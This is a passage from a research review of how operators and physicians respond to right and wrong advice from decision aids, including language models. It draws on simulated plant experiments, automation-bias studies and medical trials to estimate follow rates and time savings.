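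Their scoring penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice, which may have encouraged this caution. The aid was also no better than the participants. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids of 75% and 95% reliability in a similar task. People used the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but they counted the more reliable one's recommendations directly as evidence. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), people generally start to accumulate evidence directly from an aid when it is more reliable than they are. An aid good enough to save operators time in this way may also lead them to adopt its mistakes more readily.

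Other results give more support to a shifted starting point. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays to two groups of 46 people recruited online, with advice on whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI in some blocks and from people in others. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice. The fitted model showed a preference for agreeing, which the researchers interpret as a starting point closer to "agree". The threshold was also higher for AI advice, a sign of extra caution, but this effect was much smaller than the preference for agreeing.

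That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the results, because a preference that people hold before they look at the X-ray should not depend on whether the advice is right. In the first experiment, when the advice came from people and was wrong, "agree" needed far less evidence than "disagree" (2.58 units compared with 4.43). When it was right, the two were almost equal, and in the second experiment "agree" needed more. The estimate may include some other effect, a known risk with these models. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 publications on decisions in traffic, warns that starting point, drift and bounds can trade off against one another during fitting. It also found that a shifted starting point improved the fit only in some tasks.

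Advice could also act on the drift. In *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, people chose between a face and a car, and information about which was more likely changed how fast the evidence accumulated but not the starting point. In the numerical example, adding 0.70 to the drift for right advice and subtracting it for wrong advice gives the same accuracies as the shifted start, 97% and 64%. However, the mean times become 0.55 and 0.97, so the advisor saves 25% of the time instead of 40%.

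### From two seconds to twenty minutes

Most of these experiments used simple choices between two answers, often made within seconds. AI support does not consistently save time on longer tasks either. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants took about 41 seconds over an estimate with or without an AI recommendation, and about 57 seconds when the AI also presented evidence, which takes time to read and check.

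Control-room diagnosis may gain more from an aid, because much of the work is searching. Strickland and colleagues' task required no visual search, and they expect an aid that reliably directs attention to save time. But an advisor that points to the wrong substation also determines which measurements the operator sees next. The models above treat the operator's evidence as unaffected by the advice, so they may underestimate how often wrong advice leads to a wrong diagnosis.

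Advice may also arrive after the operator has started deciding. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support in time-critical medical cases, and participants made about a third of their decisions before the recommendation appeared. A model of a 20-minute diagnosis would have to add the advice to the running total of evidence at the minute it arrives. An operator already leaning towards the same cause might decide at once, while one close to the opposite conclusion might hardly respond.

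The diffusion model's assumption about noise may transfer worst to infrastructure operators. In the model, noise averages out, so an operator who waits longer is more often right. But a faulty meter keeps showing the same false value. If that value reverses the drift, widening the bounds from ±1 to ±1.5 raises the error rate from 88% to 95%, because the extra time adds more misleading evidence. An operator also has more than two explanations to choose from and may never think of the right one.

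These parameters would be difficult to estimate for control-room staff, because nobody can put a crew through 2,400 faults. Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for simpler patterns in realistic simulators, such as whether wrong advice lowers accuracy and slows responses. With such data, a modeller could sample each simulated operator's response time and answer as a pair, separately for right and wrong advice, without deciding which mechanism produced them.

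## Experiments with advisors that give correct advice

Experiments with a simulated formaldehyde plant measured both response times and outcomes, but only for correct advice. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups of 23 people, each of whom dealt with three faults. Most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and their mean age was 25. The analysis covers 87 of them.

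### The plant, the faults and the advisor

The plant makes formaldehyde by partly oxidising methanol with air. Its control room has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The first group worked with an unfiltered alarm list and the second with prioritised alarms. The third also had prioritised alarms but read its procedures on a screen instead of on paper. The fourth had the third group's setup plus an AI advisor, so comparing the two shows what the advisor added.

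| Scenario | Fault | Operator's task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic control of the tank pressure fails | Set the nitrogen flow by hand | Low |
| 2 | The main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow-starting backup and adjust the pump meanwhile | Medium |
| 3 | Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section, with a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator repairs the fault | High |

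In the first two scenarios, the methanol tank can implode if its pressure falls too far. The aim of the first is to keep a pressure switch from activating within seven minutes of the first alarm (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*).

The advisor is a statistical program, not a language model. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built it around a network of probabilities that links the plant's settings, readings and possible faults. To detect a fault, it looks for observations that do not fit together. For observations ε₁ to εₙ, it calculates

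$$\text{conf} = \log\frac{P(\varepsilon_1)\,P(\varepsilon_2)\cdots P(\varepsilon_n)}{P(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots,\varepsilon_n)}$$

A positive value means that the observations occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. In an invented example, the nitrogen valve is on automatic control 95% of the time and the flow is low 2% of the time, but both are true only 0.1% of the time. Unrelated observations would coincide 1.9% of the time, 19 times as often, so the measure is log 19, or about 2.9. The program then adds a possible fault to the observations and recalculates. If the measure becomes negative, the fault explains the conflict, and the advisor reports the fault.

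The operator sees the cause, the likely consequences and a shortened procedure adapted to the state of the plant. For steps that require a precise setting, a second component, trained by trial and error on the simulator, suggests one. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard in which the operator sees the suggested setting only if it lies within the range that the probability network recommends, and otherwise sees only the range.

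Mietkiewicz and colleagues built the advisor for the three faults in the experiment. For the third, they judged a model of the whole process infeasible and made a smaller one for that scenario alone. Abbas and colleagues treat the advisor's suggested settings as optimal. The results therefore apply to an advisor designed in advance for the faults that occur, which is close to the best case for a real product.

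### Time saved in the two simpler scenarios

Each fault began one minute into the run. Reaction time ran from that moment until the participant switched the affected control from automatic to manual. Recovery time ran until the low-pressure alarm cleared. Response time ended with the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve in scenario 1 and with the switch to the backup supply in scenario 2.

The table compares the group that had the advisor with the group that had only on-screen procedures. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advisor had no effect.

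| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.15) |
| Recovery time | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Does not apply |
| Response time | No significant difference (p = 0.075) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Different meaning (p = 0.06) |
| Procedures opened | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.54) | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
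| Error rate | No significant difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |

Amazu and colleagues ran 34 such tests on these two groups, so one or two p-values would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Dividing that threshold by the number of tests gives a stricter one of about 0.0015. The shorter reaction and recovery times are still significant at this stricter threshold in both scenarios.

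There is therefore good evidence that the advisor saved time, but the paper does not state how many minutes it saved. It shows the times as plots, without a table of averages. A modeller who needs a delay in minutes would have to calculate it from the published simulator logs.

It is also unclear which stage of the work became shorter, because reaction time covers detection, diagnosis and the choice of action. The advisor can help with detection and diagnosis by naming the cause before the first alarm sounds, and its shortened procedure helps with the choice of action. In scenario 1, participants with the advisor opened fewer procedures, so they probably saved some of the time by searching and reading less. In scenario 2, they opened about as many as the other group but still acted sooner, which suggests that they recognised the fault earlier.

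All participants may have found the fault unusually easy to detect. They probably expected something to go wrong during a run of 15 to 18 minutes, and it did after one minute. An operator on a quiet night shift may take longer to notice a fault, so an early warning could save more time on such a shift than in the laboratory.

Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" with the advisor in both scenarios. They graded performance by recovery time, counting the fastest quarter of participants as "optimal", so this is not separate evidence of better decisions. They measured accuracy separately, by how close each participant's setting came to the one in the written procedure. Accuracy improved in scenario 2 (p = 0.001) but not significantly in scenario 1.

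### Why fewer errors did not follow

In the first two scenarios, an error meant that the tank pressure had not recovered by the end or that the plant had shut down. Errors were so rare in scenario 1 that the advisor had almost none to prevent. Amazu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated the chance of success in that scenario at 98% or 99% in all four groups. Participants had enough time without the advisor, so the minutes it saved did not change the outcome. A simulation would show the same result if its time window were long compared with the operator's delay.

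In scenario 2, the same model gives a 91% chance of success with the advisor and 86% without it. An experiment with 21 people in each group could easily miss a real difference of that size. Even three failures without the advisor and none with it would not have been a statistically significant difference. The results are therefore compatible with the advisor preventing many errors or none.

The results of Amazu and colleagues also give no support to the assumption that a faster first response leads to fewer failures. They looked for predictors of error across all groups and scenarios, and found no cut-off in reaction time that improved the prediction. The best predictors were the number of alarms and the choice of scenario. The number of alarms may be partly a consequence of failure, since a participant who is losing control of the plant sets off more of them. Reaction time might still matter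 within a single scenario, or where the time window is shorter.

### The alarm flood

In scenario 3, the advisor made almost no measurable difference. Participants who had it acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018), but that result did not meet the stricter significance threshold.

"Response time" has a different meaning in this scenario. It measures how long the participant kept the reactor under control, up to a maximum of 18 minutes, so a longer time is better. Amazu and colleagues mark it as lower with the advisor, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). A modeller who averaged the response times from all three scenarios would count this as a further improvement, when it may mean that participants lost control sooner.

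To estimate each group's chance of success, the researchers fitted a logistic regression and a Bayesian network, which represents dependencies between variables as conditional probabilities.

| Scenario and model | Unfiltered alarms | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures added | Advisor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| 2, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
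| 3, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| 3, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The models give different results on whether the advisor helped in scenario 3. The regression has only one coefficient for the type of support, so it tends to show each extra aid shifting results in the same direction in every scenario, and could hardly reveal an advisor that helps with one fault and hinders with another. The Bayesian network is more flexible and probably reflects the raw results better, but its five-point drop could easily be due to chance. If eight of 21 people had succeeded without the advisor, 16 of 21 would have had to succeed with it for the difference to be significant.

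Prioritising the alarms seems to have helped more than the advisor. The group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors in scenario 3 than the group with the unfiltered list (p = 0.034) and kept control for longer (p = 0.002). These results also come from a long series of tests, but they are plausible because participants facing a flood of alarms may benefit more from having fewer messages to read than from an additional one.

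Another possible reason for the advisor's poor results is that a quicker diagnosis does not finish the job any sooner. Nobody in the control room can repair this fault, so the operator has to hold the temperature steady until a colleague has repaired the equipment on site.

Following the advice was also hard work. When Abbas and colleagues let the trained software control the simulated plant by itself, it corrected the disturbance in both the tank and the reactor. For the reactor, however, it kept changing the cooling temperature abruptly, in a wave-like pattern. A program can make such changes easily, but a person has to read and enter each new value and deal with the alarms in between. Abbas and colleagues examined some participants' records individually. During the alarm flood, these participants strayed further from the suggested settings and took longer to act. The researchers suggest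 either fully automating such a task or leaving it to the operator's judgement, and say the software should account for human delay when it calculates its suggestions.

Scenario 3 differed from the others in its fault, its task, its number of alarms and the model behind the advice, so the experiment cannot show which difference removed the benefit. It does show that a time saving measured on a simple fault may not carry over to a complicated one. Cascades tend to set off many alarms at once, so a simulation that applies the saving from scenarios 1 and 2 throughout a cascade may overestimate the advisor's value when the damage is greatest.

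### Conflicting reports on situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is an operator's grasp of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next. An operator who loses it because of an advisor may be less able to notice a wrong diagnosis later. Statements about situation awareness from the formaldehyde experiments contradict each other.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the advisor improves performance and reduces workload, but that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on it. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose, but they report in their results and discussion that it was lower in the group with the advisor.

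The two papers and the later one by Amazu and colleagues come from one research programme, with the same plant, the same three faults and largely the same researchers. Their agreement, for example on faster reactions, is therefore not independent confirmation. Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants, some with the advisor and some without, although the group sizes they give, 23 and 25, add up to 48.

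The way the researchers measured awareness may explain some of the contradiction. One method was to question participants during the run. Amazu and colleagues report in their data article that most participants answered at set times, particularly in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while those with the advisor answered right after specific actions. Answering just after carrying out an instruction is different from being interrupted at a fixed minute, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

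The other measure was a questionnaire on which participants rated the demands of the situation, their spare attention and their understanding. Abbas and colleagues print a formula for the score that subtracts the supply of attention from the demand for it. If they calculated the score this way, a lower value would mean that participants had more attention to spare, not that they understood less.

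Eye tracking showed that participants with the advisor looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures. Their gaze rested longer on each point, and their pupils were smaller. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as more focused work, possibly in a task that felt less demanding or less engaging. The data do not establish what participants understood, but they show that participants spent less of their attention on the procedures, which could have contradicted the advisor.

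Among participants who had the advisor, those who followed its settings more closely also scored higher on awareness. Capable participants may have done better at both, so this correlation does not show that following advice improves understanding.

Self-rated awareness was strongly associated with success. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers to their regression, it became the strongest predictor, and the type of support dropped out of the model. But participants filled in the questionnaires after each scenario, so those who had just overheated a reactor may have rated their awareness lower because they had failed. The lower awareness scores with the advisor justify measuring awareness properly in a new experiment, but they are too weak to show that the advisor reduced it.

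### Choosing procedures in a nuclear control room

An experiment on nuclear plant operation suggests that an advisor can reduce both time and errors when the task is mainly diagnosis. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested software that helps operators identify which abnormal operating procedure applies. Plants have many such procedures, and a single fault can set off alarms that belong to several. The software compares the alarms with a database of symptoms and filters out irrelevant information, and the operator then selects the procedure.

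The participants were 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new plant operators. They first had to complete training and pass a qualification test. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the software cut decision time and errors by 25% each and raised accuracy by 18%. Participants also reported less mental workload. If the error rate and accuracy added up to 100% and both changes are relative, accuracy would have risen from about 58% to about 69%.

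At that level, the students made enough errors for an improvement to show, unlike the participants in the first formaldehyde scenario. The task also differed, because choosing a procedure ends with a decision, while controlling a tank or reactor continues long after the diagnosis. A modeller could therefore more plausibly apply the 25% saving to the diagnosis time than to the whole delay between alarm and correction. In the overloaded-line example, this would cut a little over two minutes from the nine minutes of diagnosis, out of a total of 17 minutes.

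A delay-only model would include the time saved but omit the reduction in errors. However, the participants were novices, so they may benefit more than experienced crews, who should need less help to recognise familiar alarm patterns.

### Tests of software without operators

Developers often test an advisor without measuring what people do with it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that two influential approaches to decision support lacked tests of how people used them, one by Weidl and colleagues for finding the causes of industrial faults and one by Horvitz and Barry for urgent decisions. Testing the software alone can measure how often it is right and how quickly it answers, but not how long an operator takes to notice the answer, understand it and act.

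Kang and Lee (2022) describe a system that guides nuclear operators through the first response to an emergency. According to Abbas and colleagues, scenario tests showed a 95% reduction in tasks. This does not imply a 95% reduction in the operator's delay, because the few remaining tasks may be the slowest, and the operator also has to read the system's output and decide whether to accept it. Kang and Lee acknowledge the need for rigorous verification.

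Another option is to simulate the operator as well. Balaji and colleagues (2023) built a computer model of a control-room operator's thinking and compared it with 11 people who had to correct a disturbance. The model's behaviour generally matched theirs, including where it looked for information. Abbas and colleagues hope to use such a model in place of participants in future experiments. It could run through thousands of faults, far more than any crew could. However, researchers would have to calibrate its response to an advisor on experiments with real people. If the advisors in those experiments gave only correct advice, the model would have no sound basis for predicting how operators respond to wrong advice.

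The distinction between software tests and operator trials matters especially for language-model assistants. The formaldehyde advisor shows a short instruction that changes with the state of the plant, and a button blinks when the instruction changes. An operator using a language model may have to type a question and read a paragraph, possibly more than once. This reduces the time the assistant saves, and it may take longer when alarms keep interrupting. A trial should therefore time the operator from the first sign of the fault to the correction, with and without the assistant. A benchmark that scores the assistant's answers estimates its error rate, but not the time its users save.

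### What right advice cannot measure

The formaldehyde experiment estimates only two of the four quantities in the event-tree formula: u, the chance that an unaided operator fails, and a, the chance that an operator given correct advice fails. For scenario 2, the Bayesian network gives 14% for u and 9% for a.

These two numbers are not enough to decide whether the advisor is worth having. The benefit would disappear once the advisor was wrong in about 9% of events at a follow rate of 60%, or about 23% at a follow rate of 20%. In scenario 3, the same model predicts a higher chance of failure with correct advice than with none, so even a perfect advisor would bring no benefit there.

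The experiment also cannot show whether the participants who opened fewer procedures in scenario 1 were using the advisor efficiently or relying on it too much. Only trials that include wrong advice, where participants can make commission errors by following it, can show whether they would have checked the advice.

Professional operators might check more than the students did. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six participants and found that those more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the advisor. If this holds more widely, experienced operators would save less time than the students but would also be harder to mislead. A sample of six is too small to set a parameter in a model.

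Practice with correct advice may also raise the follow rate. One participant in the group with the advisor relied on the written procedures and failed, yet afterwards gave the advisor a higher trust rating than a participant who had used it. The researchers attribute this to the participant's feeling that the advice would have led to a better result. Similarly, an operator who has seen an advisor be right many times may follow it more readily, even the first time it is wrong. A follow rate measured on newly trained participants could therefore underestimate the rate in a control room that has used the advisor for a year.

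## Experiments with advisors that give wrong advice

Researchers measure the follow rate by letting people get used to a reliable advisor and then having it give a wrong diagnosis. A series of experiments in Berlin did this with a simulated life-support plant, in a task much like a control-room operator's. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report two of these experiments, with 56 and 88 engineering students, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

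### The plant and its three aids

The plant maintains the atmosphere in a remote space capsule. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and normally run automatically. Nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem.

When an alarm lights up, the operator has to identify the cause and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and they have to try again. The operator also has to attend to two side tasks: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

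Tank levels, flows and history graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds, so the researchers could log which readings each participant opened. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but the most complex faults also require the operator to intervene in the system.

In the first experiment, the 56 students trained for one session and passed a test. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups of 14. One group worked manually throughout. The second had an aid that named the cause of each fault, and the third had one that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions too, once the participant confirmed them. All three aids gave the same diagnoses. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis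 before ordering a repair.

Participants completed five 40-minute blocks with six faults each, and worked manually in the first and last. In the middle three blocks, the aids correctly diagnosed all 18 faults. At the end of the fourth block, they misdiagnosed an additional fault.

### Faster diagnosis, partly from less checking

With correct advice, participants almost always ordered the right repair at the first attempt, compared with 91% in the manual group, and were faster. The time from the alarm to the correct order averaged about 28 seconds with either of the simpler aids and 21 seconds with the aid that also carried out the actions.

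The diagnoses were identical, so better advice cannot explain these last seven seconds. Some of the saving may come from not having to choose a repair from a menu. But participants with the most automated aid also did less checking. For the most complex faults, they tended to skip the interventions needed to distinguish between two possible causes. A model that includes only delay would count all seven seconds as a benefit, even if some were saved by checking less.

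Participants still checked conscientiously by most measures. Over time they opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, but kept opening about 93% of the essential ones.

### How many followed the wrong diagnosis

Even so, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid (43%) ordered the repair for the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 participants in the manual group misdiagnosed the same fault, so most of these errors would probably not have occurred without the aid. The error rate was 43% with the aid that only gave a diagnosis, 50% with the one that also recommended actions and 36% with the one that also carried them out. The groups differed by one or two people.

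The overall rate of 43% is almost exactly the threshold above which the event tree's three control rooms did better without a shared advisor. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%, so the experiment cannot show whether such operators would fall above or below the threshold.

Manzey and colleagues counted an error when a participant followed the wrong diagnosis, but the alarm then stayed red and the participant could start again, so the 43% is not a failure rate. The event tree assumed that everyone who follows wrong advice fails. That is realistic if the time window is nearly over, but too pessimistic if several minutes remain and the display shows that the correction did not work.

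### Working without the aid again

In the last block, participants who had used an aid diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and did so faster, probably because of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the corrections for them became slightly worse at keeping the plant's oxygen level within its limits, while those who had carried out the corrections themselves became better at it.

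This effect was only just significant, and the researchers had merged two of the groups to test it. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, but add that a few hours in a laboratory may understate the effect over months or years. The event tree gives operators who reject wrong advice the same chance of failure as operators who never had an advisor. If operators who have used an advisor have lost practice, that assumption is too favourable, especially for advisors that also execute the action.

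### Three ways to make the error

Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it, so they had apparently looked at the evidence without acting on it. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it did not slow down.

The second experiment investigated why. Its 88 participants all used the most automated aid. As soon as they had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven participants had followed the diagnosis:

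- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues interpret the second pattern as looking without seeing, meaning that the participants went through the checks but no longer paid attention to the results. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Because the questions came after the decision, they may instead have read the value correctly and then misremembered it. In either case, the advice had probably affected what they believed the display had shown. The decision models described earlier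 leave out this effect.

Measuring overreliance from a log of opened readings would therefore miss some cases. The four participants who could not report the readings, and the one who knowingly ignored them, would all count as careful checkers.

### Trust after failures and after reliable service

The second experiment also varied what participants had experienced before the final wrong diagnosis. Half had already received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, the aid gave some participants 5 correct diagnoses before the final error and others 20. The table shows how many of the 22 people in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

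| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 (27%) | 0 |
| 20 | 3 (14%) | 2 (9%) |
| Both groups together | 9 (20%) | 2 (5%) |

Participants in the two longer sessions repeatedly rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell after the final error to slightly below its starting level. An early failure caused trust to drop sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, it stayed below the other group's.

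Participants who had seen an early failure continued to check more readings even as their trust recovered. They opened 97% of the essential readings, compared with 92% for the others. A modeller who estimated the follow rate from trust ratings would therefore expect the protective effect of a failure to fade sooner than it did in this experiment.

Among participants without an early failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, though the difference could be due to chance. This does not support the concern that practice with correct advice makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, but the longest session had only two hours of simulated work.

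### Why 21% in one study and 74% in another

Two earlier experiments with the same kind of plant gave very different results. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that 74% of 23 students (probably 17) followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues later gave the figure as 75%. In an experiment that Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published the same year, 21% of 24 participants (probably five) did so. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

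Training could explain part of the difference between the two studies. Some participants in the 21% study had experienced wrong diagnoses in training, while none in the 74% study had. But even if only half the participants in the 21% study lacked this experience and that half made all five errors, their error rate would have been about 42%, still below 74%.

Participants in the 74% study also checked little, opening on average only 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. Those who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49%, while those who caught it had opened 89%. This difference helps to explain who made the error, but not why the group checked so little overall.

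The fault in Bahner and colleagues' experiment may have been harder to diagnose. They had no manual group, so some of the 17 might have chosen the wrong repair even without advice. In the later experiment, the manual group showed that the fault was easy to identify unaided. The gap remains partly unexplained, so a modeller should use the two figures to set a range instead of averaging them.

### When the aid stays silent

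Bahner and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study omission errors. They told all participants that the aid could fail. In training, half of the participants also experienced two faults that the aid did not report. In the test, the aid did not report the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults.

The first time the advisor failed to report a fault, 80% of the participants who had only been warned did not notice it before the plant reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The second time, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice the fault in time. The first group seems to have learned from one real miss what it had not learned from the warning, although each percentage represents only about ten people.

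The two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, so experience with silence did not protect participants against them. Participants seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, each with its own reliability. A model therefore needs one follow rate for silence and another for wrong diagnoses.

Skitka and colleagues had studied both errors earlier, with participants who monitored aircraft-style gauges. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), participants knew that the gauges were completely reliable and the computer was not. Only some participants had the computer's help, but both groups faced the same events that the computer did not report. The researchers concluded that the computer had made people less vigilant.

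Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives an overall accuracy of 88.7% with the aid and 83.7% without it. The aid was right 88% of the time, so participants who used it did about as well as the aid alone. On the six events that the aid missed, people without an aid were right 97% of the time. The aid therefore helped on average but caused errors on events that people found easy by themselves, which a modeller would miss by looking only at overall accuracy.

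### Whether more automation misleads people more

Two other experiments, both summarised by Manzey and colleagues, suggest that a wrong aid does more harm when it recommends an action than when it only informs. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid that distinguished icing on the wings from icing on the tailplane. One version left the choice of action to the pilot, while the other also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than without any aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance fell further with the version that recommended a response.

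In simulated military command decisions, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best decision.

Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between their own three aids, but with groups of 14 they could easily have missed one. The type of action may also matter. All three aids gave a complete diagnosis, and a participant who accepted it had little left to decide.

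In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their pooled analysis of 18 experiments. They were looking for a pattern in which more automation improves performance while it works and worsens it when it fails, which they named the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by amount of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure.

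For the second correlation, "failure" meant that the automation had broken down completely and the operator had to work without it. The researchers grouped commission errors with questionnaire scores under situation awareness, where the correlation was −0.29. The analysis therefore supports the concern about lost manual skill more directly than the claim that more automation raises the follow rate. It also used ranks instead of effect sizes, so it cannot supply a number for a simulation.

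The drop in performance after a breakdown was larger in experiments that compared aids that only inform with aids that also select an action. That result probably depends on very few experiments, since only nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown. It still gives some reason to model operators who are used to receiving finished plans as more likely to fail when unaided.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found a different result with professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, and their performance in the failure task did not measurably decline.

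Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, rather than in the computerised procedures, which kept working correctly. They also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the expected pattern. Although Wickens and colleagues are defending their own theory, their main objection matters for the follow rate. The crews never received a wrong recommendation, so their good performance does not show how they would have responded to one.

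### Physicians with wrong advice from language models

The direct evidence on language models comes mainly from medicine. Physicians in these trials usually read a written case and name a diagnosis. Unlike operators, they do not have to stabilise running equipment within minutes, and they often cannot check a reading that would show whether they are right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies used static cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

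A trial registered in 2025 as *Trust or Verify?* planted errors in AI advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

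Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they scored 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9%. If only those who consulted ChatGPT lost points, their average loss was about 20 points. These figures do not measure how often physicians followed the wrong advice, because a physician can lose marks for weaker reasoning without adopting the wrong diagnosis. The trial does show that wrong advice worsens trained professionals' performance even when they are free to ignore it.

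*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a follow rate. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. They had to judge whether the sources supported the answer before making their final choice. The wrong answers were real model errors, so the researchers did not control when they occurred.

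The model raised the physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. Because the physicians recorded their own answers first, this figure excludes those who would have been wrong without the model.

Physicians abandoned their own answer far more often when they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer (15 of 23 cases) than when they saw no support (two of 25). The researchers did not assign the sources at random, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a single follow rate may be too crude to model an assistant that quotes manuals or past incidents, because a wrong answer seems far more likely to mislead when it comes with a plausible reference.

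Experience may make people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% in every group to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the most experienced. The experiment did not involve a language model, and an advisor that is wrong in 30% of cases would be a poor one. But the results suggest that a follow rate measured on novices may be too high for experienced operators, who may still often follow wrong advice.

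*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased answers greatly reduced the gain. Wrong advice may therefore do the most harm to the people who stand to benefit most from an advisor.

### Remedies

Warnings alone did not prevent the errors in Berlin, where every participant had received one. Experiencing a wrong diagnosis was more effective. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only 5% of participants who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed a later one, compared with 20% of the others. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if failure training reduces the errors without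 eliminating them. Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of this training within hours, so a modeller should not assume that one exercise protects a crew for years. Exercises should include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, because practice with one did not protect against the other.

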